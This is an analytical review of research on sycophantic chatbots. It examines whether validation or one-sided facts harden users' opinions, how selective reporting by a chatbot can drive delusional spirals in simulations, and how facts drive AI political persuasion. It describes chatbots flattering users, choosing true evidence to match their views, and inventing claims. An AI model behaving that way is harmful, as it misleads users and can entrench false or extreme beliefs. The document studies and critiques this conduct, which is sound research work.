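Opinions can differ between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbot groups because supporting facts harden opinions or because opposing facts soften them. If the 2.68-point increase in the gun-control experiment was also relative to the control group, the two groups in that experiment ended about five points apart, and softening accounted for 46% of that difference.

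In the third experiment, several quite different sets of changes could produce a gap with facts and no gap without them. The table gives three invented examples, with each change in extremity measured against the control group.

| What happens | Sycophantic, facts | Disagreeable, facts | Sycophantic, no facts | Disagreeable, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts harden opinions | +4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
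| Opposing facts soften opinions | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation hardens opinions, and so does a challenge without facts | +3 | −2 | +3 | +3 |

In every row, the gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots is five points with facts and zero without. But supporting facts harden opinions only in the top row. In the bottom row, validation causes all the hardening. The comparison without facts doesn't show this because defending a view against an unsupported challenge hardens it just as much.

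The gun-control experiment counts against the middle row, since the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity. It is consistent with the bottom row, which also has an increase with the sycophantic chatbot and a decrease with the disagreeable one. But the bottom row requires two unrelated effects to be about the same size, which makes it less likely than the top row. Two further comparisons would distinguish these two rows better than any argument about likelihood. In the top row, the sycophantic chatbot without facts should match the control group, and adding facts should raise extremity by four points. In the bottom row, the sycophantic chatbot without facts should exceed the control group by three points, and adding facts should make no difference.

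Comparing the two sycophantic chatbots also removes most of the effect of stating one's view, because both groups discuss a political issue with an approving chatbot. A comparison with the control group leaves that effect in.

### How large an effect of validation could go unnoticed

Iyer reports the changes in extremity without margins of error, but a rough calculation can show how large a difference the experiment could have missed between the chatbots without facts.

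For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference between their average changes is

σ√(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. The gun-control experiment had about 271 people per group if the groups were equal. For an increase of 2.68 points to be significant, its standard error could be at most 2.68/1.96 = 1.37, which means that σ was at most about 16 points. The third experiment had about 237 people per group. The table applies the formula to groups of that size, using 16 as a high value for σ and the 10 points of the earlier example as a lower one.

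| | σ = 10 | σ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference between two chatbots | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 95% margin of error | ±1.8 | ±2.9 |
| Standard error of the difference between the gap with facts and the gap without | 1.3 | 2.1 |

If the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots without facts produced exactly equal results, the experiment could rule out a five-point gap between them, like the one in the gun-control experiment, but not a 1.5-point gap. If validation truly produced a 1.5-point gap, an experiment with these numbers would miss it 60% to 80% of the time. A gap of that size would not be negligible, since it is more than half of the 2.68-point increase that prompted the inquiry.

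The same limits apply to the comparison between the sycophantic chatbot without facts and the control group. The result therefore supports the claim that validation alone has no large effect on how extreme people's views are after a short political chat, but only weakly supports the claim that it has no effect at all.

The claim that facts matter more than validation also needs a direct test of whether the gap is larger with facts than without. If the true gap were five points with facts and zero without, the difference would be 3.8 standard errors at the lower value of σ and 2.4 at the higher one, so a test on this sample would probably detect it. If the gap without facts were two points instead, the chance of detecting the difference would fall to between 30% and 65%.

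These participants were divided among GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. An even split would put about 79 people in each combination of model and chatbot, and the margin of error for a comparison between two such groups is at least ±3 points. The average across the three models is more general than a result from one model, but it can't show that each of them works in the same way. Published rankings don't help much either, because a model's place depends on which behavior the benchmark measures. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation and related habits in personal advice.

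Facts could also have leaked into the chatbots that were supposed to leave them out. This would be a bigger worry if the researchers had found that the sycophantic chatbot without facts hardened opinions, because the leaked facts could have been responsible. But leaked facts would tend to create a gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable versions, and the researchers found no such gap. The same reasoning applies to arguments that contain no facts, such as an appeal to the right to defend one's family. The chatbots without facts could still have made these arguments, but if they did, the arguments don't seem to have moved people much.

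Leakage in the other direction could weaken the conclusion more. A sycophantic chatbot that offers facts might also validate users more strongly, by telling them that the evidence proves them right. Extra validation would then cause some of the hardening that the researchers attribute to facts. Matching the amount of approving language in the two sycophantic versions would control for this.

The conclusion about certainty needs more caution than the one about extremity. Rathje and colleagues attribute both effects to one-sided facts, but the comparison Iyer describes between chats with and without facts concerns extremity. Ye and colleagues, who include Rathje, later summarised the experiment by saying that one-sided facts "primarily increase attitude extremity", and did not mention certainty. There is also reason to expect validation to raise certainty more than extremity, since a chatbot's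 "you're right" can make a person surer of an opinion of 70 without giving them any reason to move to 75.

### What people enjoyed, and what they failed to notice

Across the experiments, people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. Rathje and colleagues attribute people's enjoyment of sycophantic chatbots to validation. If they are right, people should enjoy the sycophantic chatbot more than the disagreeable one even when neither provides facts, and adding facts should change that gap little.

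This result also strengthens the finding about extremity. Validation might have no visible effect on opinions because the chatbots validated too weakly for anyone to notice, as may have happened in Sun and Wang's experiment. But if people clearly enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot without facts more than the disagreeable one without facts, they must have noticed a difference in how the two treated them. The lack of an effect on extremity is more informative because the manipulation was strong enough to affect enjoyment.

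It is less clear that people enjoyed the validation itself. The agreeable chatbot was compared with one that contradicted people, and most people find it tiresome to be contradicted about abortion or guns. The gap in enjoyment could therefore come mainly from dislike of the disagreeable chatbot. The third experiment did not include a chatbot that discussed the issue without approving or contradicting, which would have shown how much validation and contradiction each contributed to the gap. The pet conversations are a poor substitute, because chatting about dogs is pleasant for reasons unrelated to validation.

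If people merely dislike being challenged, a company could remove the compliments from its chatbot and users would enjoy it almost as much, as long as the chatbot didn't argue with everyone.

People's choice of chatbot also affects how far the results apply outside the experiments. In ordinary life, the people who use agreeable chatbots most are those who like them. Their opinions might harden more than the average participant's, perhaps because they are less critical of what they read. Their opinions might equally harden less if they are already firm and these users know all the supporting facts.

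The preprint's most troubling finding is that people viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. People who think a source is fair have no reason to allow for what it leaves out, so even careful reasoners may mistake a selection of true facts for a summary of the evidence.

Given these ratings, a questionnaire that asks participants whether a chatbot presented both sides fairly may mostly measure whether the chatbot agreed with them. Researchers have to read the transcripts to find out what it left out.

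Beyond politics, talking with the sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Many people who rate themselves above average are right, but random assignment makes the groups equally intelligent and empathetic on average. A short conversation is also unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent. If one group's ratings are higher after the chats, the chatbots have inflated them.

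These self-ratings are better evidence of overconfidence than the increase in political certainty. Gun control is partly a question of values, so there is no correct answer to compare a person's certainty with. Someone who becomes surer of their position may be overconfident, or may have been too hesitant before.

The preprint's abstract gives a cause for the effects on extremity, certainty and enjoyment, but not for the effect on self-ratings. Validation is the obvious candidate, because facts about gun deaths in the United States have no bearing on how empathetic a user is, while a chatbot that calls a user's opinion thoughtful is also praising the user. Facts could still raise self-ratings indirectly, if people who have just read a series of facts supporting their opinion conclude that they must be perceptive to have held it. If validation is responsible, the sycophantic chatbot without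 facts should inflate self-ratings about as much as the version with them.

Validation may not be harmless even if it leaves political opinions unchanged. A chatbot that inflates people's view of their own intelligence could make them less willing to listen to others, including on subjects they never discussed with it.

### The chatbot that the experiment left out

The third experiment had no chatbot that gave people one-sided supporting facts without also validating them, so it was missing one cell of the two-by-two design. One chatbot only validated people, another did both, and the control conversation can stand in, rather roughly, for a chatbot that did neither.

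Suppose that, compared with the control group, validation alone does not change extremity and the combination raises it by 3 points. The table uses the formulas from the last section to show how the effects would depend on the missing chatbot's results.

| Change with facts only | Main effect of facts | Main effect of validation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| +1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
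| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the top row, facts harden opinions and validation has no effect. In the bottom row, opinions harden only when people get both, so facts and validation have equal main effects. The third experiment can't distinguish between these rows, even if every condition it included were measured with perfect precision. It can test whether facts widen the gap between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, but that is a different interaction from the one in the table.

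It is therefore more accurate to say that validation without facts did not detectably harden opinions than to say that facts alone were responsible. The experiment removed the facts from a sycophantic chatbot and left the praise, but most people who want to fix sycophancy propose removing the praise and leaving the facts. That fix would not reduce the hardening of opinions at all if the top row is right, and would prevent it entirely if the bottom row is right.

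The bias ratings are one reason to take the lower rows seriously. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, perhaps partly because the chatbots were friendly and approving. They might trust the same list of facts less in a flat tone because it would seem more like a campaign leaflet. But people may consider any source fair when its facts suit them, whatever its manner. In that case, they would trust the chatbot just as much without the praise, and their opinions would harden just as much.

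The missing chatbot would also have to avoid agreeing with the user outright, which is harder than avoiding compliments. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and classified the behaviours as explicit or implicit, and as concerning the user's position or the user as a person. The validation in Rathje's experiments can cover several of these categories, since a chatbot told to affirm someone's perspective may endorse the opinion, praise the person's reasoning and sympathise with their feelings. Selecting evidence that favours an opinion, without endorsing the opinion, is implicit and concerns the position. Of the 70 papers, 30 dealt with explicit agreement on subjective matters and 16 with the implicit kind, some counted under both.

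Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vennemeyer and others, which found that a model's internal representations of agreement and praise are separable and that researchers can increase or decrease each independently. In principle, an experimenter could therefore add not only a facts-only chatbot but also two validating ones, one that endorses the user's opinion and another that praises the user without taking a side. "You're right about gun control" gives a person some reason to be surer of their view, while "you've clearly thought hard about this" mostly gives them a reason to feel pleased. The sycophantic chatbots in the third experiment could do both, so even a precise estimate for the version without facts would average over two behaviors that might affect certainty quite differently.

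## Selected evidence without praise

A chatbot can make someone surer of an opinion without praising them, even if that person reasons well. Suppose a user gives even odds to the claim that a certain diet lowers blood pressure. Studies of diets are unreliable, so two in three will support the claim if it is true, and one in three will if it is false. A supporting study is twice as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, each supporting study doubles the odds that the claim is true.

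The chatbot describes three supporting studies, all of them real. A user who takes them for a random sample of the research calculates

1:1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8:1,

which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

Another user knows that the chatbot would show only supporting studies, and that enough research exists for it to find three whether or not the claim is true. Seeing the three studies therefore multiplies this user's odds by 1, and the user stays at 50%. Both users read the same studies, but they have different beliefs about how the chatbot chose them.

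Many people will be somewhere in between. If a user thinks it equally likely that the chatbot chose studies at random or chose only supporting ones, the probability of seeing three supporting studies is ½ × 1 + ½ × 8/27 = 35/54 if the claim is true, and ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/27 = 28/54 if it is false. Seeing them multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.25, which raises its probability from 50% to 56%. So a fairly mild suspicion removes most of the effect, but only for users who have it, and the people in Rathje's experiments thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased.

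### A guessing game with even numbers

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University modeled the general case in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user who reasons by Bayes' rule tells a chatbot a hypothesis, h\*, chosen with probability equal to the user's belief in it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and replies with an example drawn from the real world. Over many replies, the user's belief settles on the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example drawn as if h\* were true, and the user mistakes it for independent evidence.

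If d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the sycophantic chatbot's example, then averaging over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might get gives

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Each user therefore becomes more certain, but users on average get no closer to the truth. If 100 users all give one hypothesis a 60% probability and its rival 40%, a long conversation will leave about 60 of them nearly certain of the first and 40 nearly certain of the second. Their average belief in the first hypothesis will still be 60%.

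Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason's participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. They tended to guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and to test it with sets that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. The actual rule was that the numbers increase, so these sets fit it too and taught them little.

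In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the examples after the first. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They then did the same with two more sets of numbers, both chosen by the chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot five different versions of its instructions.

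| Chatbot | How it chose the numbers | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess but fit the rule, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions on numbers; told to validate the participant | 11.8% | Plotted only |
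| Confirming | To fit both the guess and the rule, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instructions beyond running the task | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fivefold difference that the researchers highlight is therefore between random examples (29.5%) and the unmodified chatbot (5.9%). This difference of 23.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 34, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The chatbot told to confirm people's guesses did slightly better than the unmodified one.

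The random, disconfirming and confirming chatbots had to give examples that fit the true rule, so none of them gave false information. Yet participants' confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 20.6 with disconfirming ones, a highly significant difference. Two-thirds of this gap comes from people losing confidence when an example contradicted their guess. Some of the 9.5-point rise might come from repeating a guess three times, and no group kept guessing without new examples, which would have tested this. Participants also rated their confidence in whatever rule they had in mind at the time, so those in the random group who ended with low confidence had presumably often dropped one guess and were rating another.

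The results for discovery are less clear than those for confidence. The discovery rate was 14.1% with the disconfirming chatbot and 8.4% with the confirming one, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.143). This may be because sets chosen to contradict a guess aren't a fair sample. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "increasing even numbers", which also counted as a wrong answer. Random sets were more likely to be out of order, and so to show that order didn't matter. For similar reasons, a chatbot instructed to argue with its user might be a poor remedy for one that agrees too much.

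Batista and Griffiths also claim that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent. Their test counted discovery rates as equivalent if they were within 11.9 percentage points of each other. That margin is wider than the 8.2-point difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots, which they report as significant. For confidence, the margin was 11.3 points, twice the default chatbot's effect on confidence. The two chatbots may well have similar effects, but these tests would also have counted some differences large enough to matter as equivalent.

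More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the random group's discovery rate would still be about 25% even if a sixth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule.

Only the agreeable chatbot was told to praise people, by validating their thinking enthusiastically and making them feel intelligent and correct, so deliberate praise doesn't explain the differences among the random, disconfirming and confirming groups. The other chatbots may still have praised people without being told to, since a remark like "nice thinking" fits more naturally after numbers that match someone's guess than after numbers that contradict it. Batista and Griffiths didn't measure how approving the replies were, so the confirming group may have received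 more validation as well as more favourable evidence.

Comparing the agreeable chatbot with the default one comes closest to testing the effect of praise, because neither had instructions about which numbers to choose. People who used the agreeable chatbot found the rule twice as often, but with about 100 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that adding praise made the rule harder to find. The effect of praise on confidence is harder to judge because the researchers plotted the agreeable group's mean without stating it, but that mean was no higher than the confirming group's 9.5 points.

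People have no prior convictions about a number game, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift. Rathje and colleagues did trace the hardening of political opinions to one-sided facts, which is consistent with the number game result. Conlon and Schwardmann list the number game among the reasons to worry that AI confirms what people already believe, but they think their own evidence on AI advice should ease that worry.

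### A chatbot that never lies

In a longer conversation, the user's opinion affects which evidence the chatbot gives, and that evidence affects the opinion the user states next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to try to explain why some people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. One of these people, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

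The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and "safe" is true. The user starts at 50%. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. At 70% for "safe", they say "safe" seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
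3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false answer. That requires 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, since the odds must reach 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

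If a user happens to say early on that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot gives them evidence of danger, which makes them more likely to say it again and get more. The chatbot does this without aiming to persuade anyone that vaccines are dangerous. With a fully sycophantic chatbot (π = 1), half of the simulated users spiral, because whichever answer gets ahead tends to stay ahead. With an impartial one (π = 0), under 1% do, by chance. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π and found significantly more spirals even at π = 0.1 than at π = 0. They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level, so the feedback loop does harm beyond that of the false claims alone.

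They then simulated a "factual sycophant", which reports only true evidence but chooses which piece to report. Its effect is clearest at π = 1. When the user says "dangerous", the chatbot can support them unless both pieces favour safety, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. So 64% of the reports this user gets favour danger, although only 40% of the evidence does. When the user says "safe", 84% of the reports favour safety.

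If p is the user's belief in the truth, the chance that the next report favours the truth is

0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p.

At p = 0.5 this probability is 0.6, the same as with an impartial chatbot. It drops below a half when p is below 0.29, so once the user's belief falls that far, true reports tend to push them further from the truth. Over a whole conversation, these probabilities produce a spiral in roughly 15% of cases. Chandra and colleagues report the same pattern. They found fewer spirals than when the chatbot could invent evidence, but significantly more than with the impartial one, even at π = 0.1.

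The 15% figure depends heavily on the chatbot having only two pieces of evidence to choose from. With ten, the chance that all of them favour safety is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the factual sycophant could nearly always find a true point for either side and would be almost as dangerous as one that lies. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten pieces of evidence on most subjects people argue about.

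Chandra and colleagues describe their chatbot as validating the user, but it only reports evidence and never praises the user. The model therefore shows that a biased choice of facts is enough, in principle, to cause a spiral, but it can't show that this caused Torres's spiral or anyone else's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations of people who reported harm, and these were full of approval. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

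The loop itself has better support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits statistical models to chat logs and finds that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits significantly better than one that omits the chatbot's influence on the user. This result doesn't show whether the influence came from the chatbots' praise or from what they presented as evidence.

### When the user knows

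In the three-study example, knowing how the chatbot chose the studies protected the user completely. Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated user more realistic knowledge. This "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. The user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then works out both π and the truth about vaccines from the replies.

Informed users spiralled much less often. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often with a chatbot that could invent evidence than with an impartial one. At higher values, the chatbot agreed with them so regularly that they noticed and stopped trusting it. The factual sycophant was harder to detect, and spirals kept becoming more common as π rose. It was more dangerous to informed users than the chatbot that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting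 facts leaves a weaker statistical pattern than inventing them. A factual sycophant sometimes has no evidence that supports the user and must contradict them, which makes it look fair.

These increases are small. Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* with 50 rounds and a chatbot that could invent evidence. At π = 0.8, 44.5% of naive users spiralled, while fewer than 0.2% of informed users did at any level of π. He simulated at most 1,500 conversations per level for informed users, too few to detect the slight increases that Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000. They argue that even a slight increase matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

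Konigsberg also had each user talk to a friend afterwards. At π = 0.8, the friend's final belief in the truth was 9.8 points lower when the user was naive, and 9.4 points lower when the user was informed, than when the user had talked with an impartial chatbot. He concludes that informed users carry a hidden distortion and pass it on. But most of the 9.4 points have a simpler explanation. An informed user learns very little from a heavily sycophantic chatbot and stays near 50%, so they have little to tell the friend, while a user of an impartial chatbot would have learned the truth and shared it. Knowing that evidence is selected protects people from false confidence, but it doesn't give them the evidence the chatbot left out.

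Real people may not use a warning the way the simulated user does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no banner did, and thought it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right.

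The evidence that the warning failed is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The results for this warning didn't meet that standard, because the intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 for people's belief that they were in the right and up to 0.17 for their willingness to repair the relationship. The estimated effect on how objective the chatbot seemed was also small, at 0.11, and not much larger than the 0.08 for belief in being in the right, so the warning may have had a small effect on both.

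The warning did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through such feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't change. If so, the simulated user is a poor model of the people in these conversations, since it has no feelings and responds only to evidence.

### When approval counts as evidence

The number game and the simulations do not include praise, but a user may also treat a chatbot's approval as evidence of being right. Students do this with a demanding teacher who rarely says "you're right" to anyone who is wrong.

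The strength of this evidence depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(AI approves | the view is sound) / P(AI approves | the view is unsound).

Suppose a user believes that a chatbot approves of 80% of sound views and 10% of unsound ones. The ratio is 8, so "you're right" raises their confidence from 50% to 89%, the same increase as for the user who trusted the three studies. If they believe that the chatbot approves of 95% of views whether sound or not, the ratio is 1, and the same words should leave their confidence at 50%.

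An experiment could therefore find that validation without facts makes people surer of their opinions, but not show why. They might have become less critical because they enjoyed the approval, or they might have taken it as an expert's verdict. What a developer should do depends on the explanation. If people treat approval as a verdict, a chatbot that approved more selectively would give them better grounds for confidence. But people may respond just as strongly to praise they know is empty if the pleasure is responsible.

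In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested empty praise on 41 people who worked on a task with a computer. Some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, but they still felt better, rated their performance more highly and thought better of the computer than people who got generic feedback. People who received sincere praise responded similarly. Since the empty praise had a likelihood ratio of 1, its effect is hard to explain as information. But with about 14 people per group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between sincere and empty praise, and it measured how people saw themselves and the computer, not their opinions on an issue.

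To separate the two explanations for opinions, researchers would have to vary both whether the chatbot approves and what people believe about its standards. They could tell half of the participants that the chatbot endorses only views that pass a strict check, and the other half that it endorses whatever users write. Within each half, randomly chosen participants would receive approval in identical words, with no facts about the issue. To keep the descriptions honest, the researchers would need to build both chatbots and compare only conversations in which their replies match. If approval works only by giving people information, it should raise confidence in the first half and have no effect in the second. In that case, participants who get no approval from the strict chatbot should even lose confidence, because a sound view would probably have earned it. If approval works only by making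 people feel good, it should raise confidence about equally in both halves.

Researchers would also need to ask participants how often they think the chatbot approves of sound views and how often it approves of unsound ones. The two answers give each participant's own likelihood ratio. Without them, researchers couldn't distinguish a participant who ignored the description from one who believed it and was flattered anyway.

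A flaw in the design is that praise from a strict judge probably feels better than praise from an indiscriminate one, so a larger effect in the first half could come from greater pleasure as well as better information. One way to avoid this is to have the strict chatbot approve of an essay by a stranger who holds the participant's view for the same reasons. The participant then learns just as much about whether the view is sound, without being praised.

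## Removing the evidence or the rapport from persuasive conversations

Persuasive conversations are useful for separating the effects of validation from those of facts, because a chatbot that argues against someone's opinion can hardly tell them that they are right. It can validate them only through rapport, such as by acknowledging their worries or thanking them for explaining their view. Rapport may make people more willing to listen, but it gives them little reason to think that the AI's side is correct.

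The drawback of these experiments is that they test what changes people's opinions, not what hardens them. Facts that oppose a person's opinion are more likely to be new to them than facts that support it, so facts could matter a great deal for changing opinions and much less for hardening them.

### Debunking conspiracy theories without evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20% after they talked with an AI that argued against it, and that the effect was still there two months later. The researchers have posted a correction archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

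Costello and colleagues then tried to find out why the conversations worked. In the working paper *Just the facts* (2025), 1,297 people each talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the experiment. In some versions, the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others, the AI kept its answers concise, or offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. None of these changes undermined the effect, which disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

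The information-only version probably comes closest to removing the rapport, because an AI that isn't trying to persuade people is less likely to charm them. People still changed their minds in this version. But GPT-4 may have been friendly anyway, so this is only indirect evidence that rapport was unnecessary.

The null result without counterevidence is more direct, but a small effect of charm or storytelling could have gone unnoticed. With an even split, each version would have about 162 people. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error for comparing two versions would be about ±4.4 points.

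Two other findings in *Just the facts* also suggest that evidence persuaded participants, though less strongly than the experimental result does. First, reasoning-based tactics were the only ones that statistically accounted for the change in belief. But the AI's tactics partly depend on what the participant says, and people who ask for reasons may be easier to persuade with them. Second, participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. But people like to think that evidence persuaded them, and few would say that rapport changed their minds.

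*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. In every conversation, an AI argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers randomly varied whether they presented it as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it had a human-like conversational tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell, with no significant differences between the versions. If people had changed their minds to please whoever they were talking to, the size of the drop should have depended on whether they thought it was a person.

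With about 240 people in each of the four combinations, the margin of error for the effect of the label or the tone is about 0.13 standard deviations, or 2.5 points if the standard deviation is again 20. The experiment would probably have detected a large advantage for the human expert. It is weaker evidence about validation, because a human-like tone can be disapproving and the AI contradicted people in every version.

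### Asking for votes without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar tests on voters. In the first, 2,306 people in the United States discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI randomly assigned to favour either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups differed by an average of 2.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale of preference between the candidates.

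In the peer reviews, which Nature published under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that the evidence on why the AI persuaded people was only correlational. Lin and colleagues responded with two more experiments, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which they barred some of the AIs from using particular methods.

Both AIs had instructions to be positive and respectful, and both began by gently acknowledging the voter's views. The ordinary AI was also instructed to be fact-based. The no-facts AI had to keep its remarks general and use analogies and metaphors, and it could not use specific facts, counterevidence or any persuasion based on reasons. In one conversation about the economy, it compared Mark Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener.

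The table shows the gap in candidate preference between people who talked with one AI and people who talked with the opposing AI. Each AI alone moved people by about half that much.

| | Canada (1,530 people) | Poland (2,118 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| No-facts AI | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 59% | 78% |

Both losses are highly statistically significant, but their sizes are less certain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the share of the effect lost between 33% and 84% in Canada, and between just over half and all of it in Poland.

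People's stated votes moved in the same direction. In Canada, the ordinary AI that favoured Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, and the no-facts version raised it by 2.5. In Poland, removing the facts reduced the effect on first-round votes for Rafał Trzaskowski from 9.5 to 6.7 points, and for Karol Nawrocki from 6.3 to 1.9. These differences were not significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to support Lin and colleagues' suggestion that the versions had the same effect.

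"Facts" here means factual claims, some of which were false. An AI fact-checker rated the ordinary AI's statements in Canada and Poland at about 80 out of 100 for accuracy. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump AI was 22.5 points less accurate than the pro-Harris AI but no more persuasive. The experiments therefore show that removing factual claims weakens persuasion, but not that the claims have to be true.

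### The persuasion that remained

The no-facts AI still produced a gap of about 4 points in Canada, clearly above zero, and about 2 in Poland, not quite significant. Rapport and storytelling are one explanation, because when Lin and colleagues coded the conversations for persuasive strategies, the no-facts AI relied more on stories, rapport, enthusiasm and positive associations.

The no-facts AI may also have used some facts, although Lin and colleagues write that its instructions almost entirely eliminated facts and evidence. For Canada, their supplementary tables cover 2,978 accuracy ratings from 766 ordinary conversations (3.9 per conversation) and 1,497 from 764 no-facts conversations (2.0 per conversation). If the fact-checker skipped messages with nothing to check, the no-facts AI still made checkable claims in about half as many messages per conversation as the ordinary AI. Even the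 ship metaphor ended with a reference to Carney's "proven track record".

A voter may also have treated the AI's preference as an expert's verdict on the candidates. Finally, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and some may have shifted their rating to be obliging. These explanations are hard to separate because each would produce a small movement towards the AI's candidate.

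### What else disappeared with the facts

One referee thought the no-facts instructions were confusing and "extremely lobotomizing". The AI had to focus on a candidate's qualifications without using specific facts about them, and the referee asked what an unspecific fact would be. If the instructions merely made the conversations bad, the loss of persuasion would be weak evidence that facts persuade people.

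Lin and colleagues replied that they had modelled the instructions on the no-evidence version in *Just the facts*, where GPT-4 had also turned to stories and metaphors. They added sample replies to show that the AI was writing coherent arguments, and the referee was satisfied. The samples are coherent but repetitive and rather empty, and a good human speechwriter could probably do better even without statistics.

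Removing an ingredient can make a conversation shorter, odder or vaguer, and one project handles these problems better than the other. Length is unlikely to explain the null result in *Just the facts*, because concise answers with evidence still worked. Oddness is a less likely explanation in Poland than the referee feared. Another Polish version had an equally strict ban on personalising the message and the same notice that the AI was part of a research study, yet it lost little of its persuasive effect. A strange and restrictive prompt therefore doesn't by itself stop a conversation from persuading people.

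Vagueness is harder to rule out as an explanation. A chatbot without facts has little to be specific about, so people may have responded to how specific the ordinary replies were as well as to their evidence. An experiment could test this with an AI that tells detailed personal stories irrelevant to which candidate is better.

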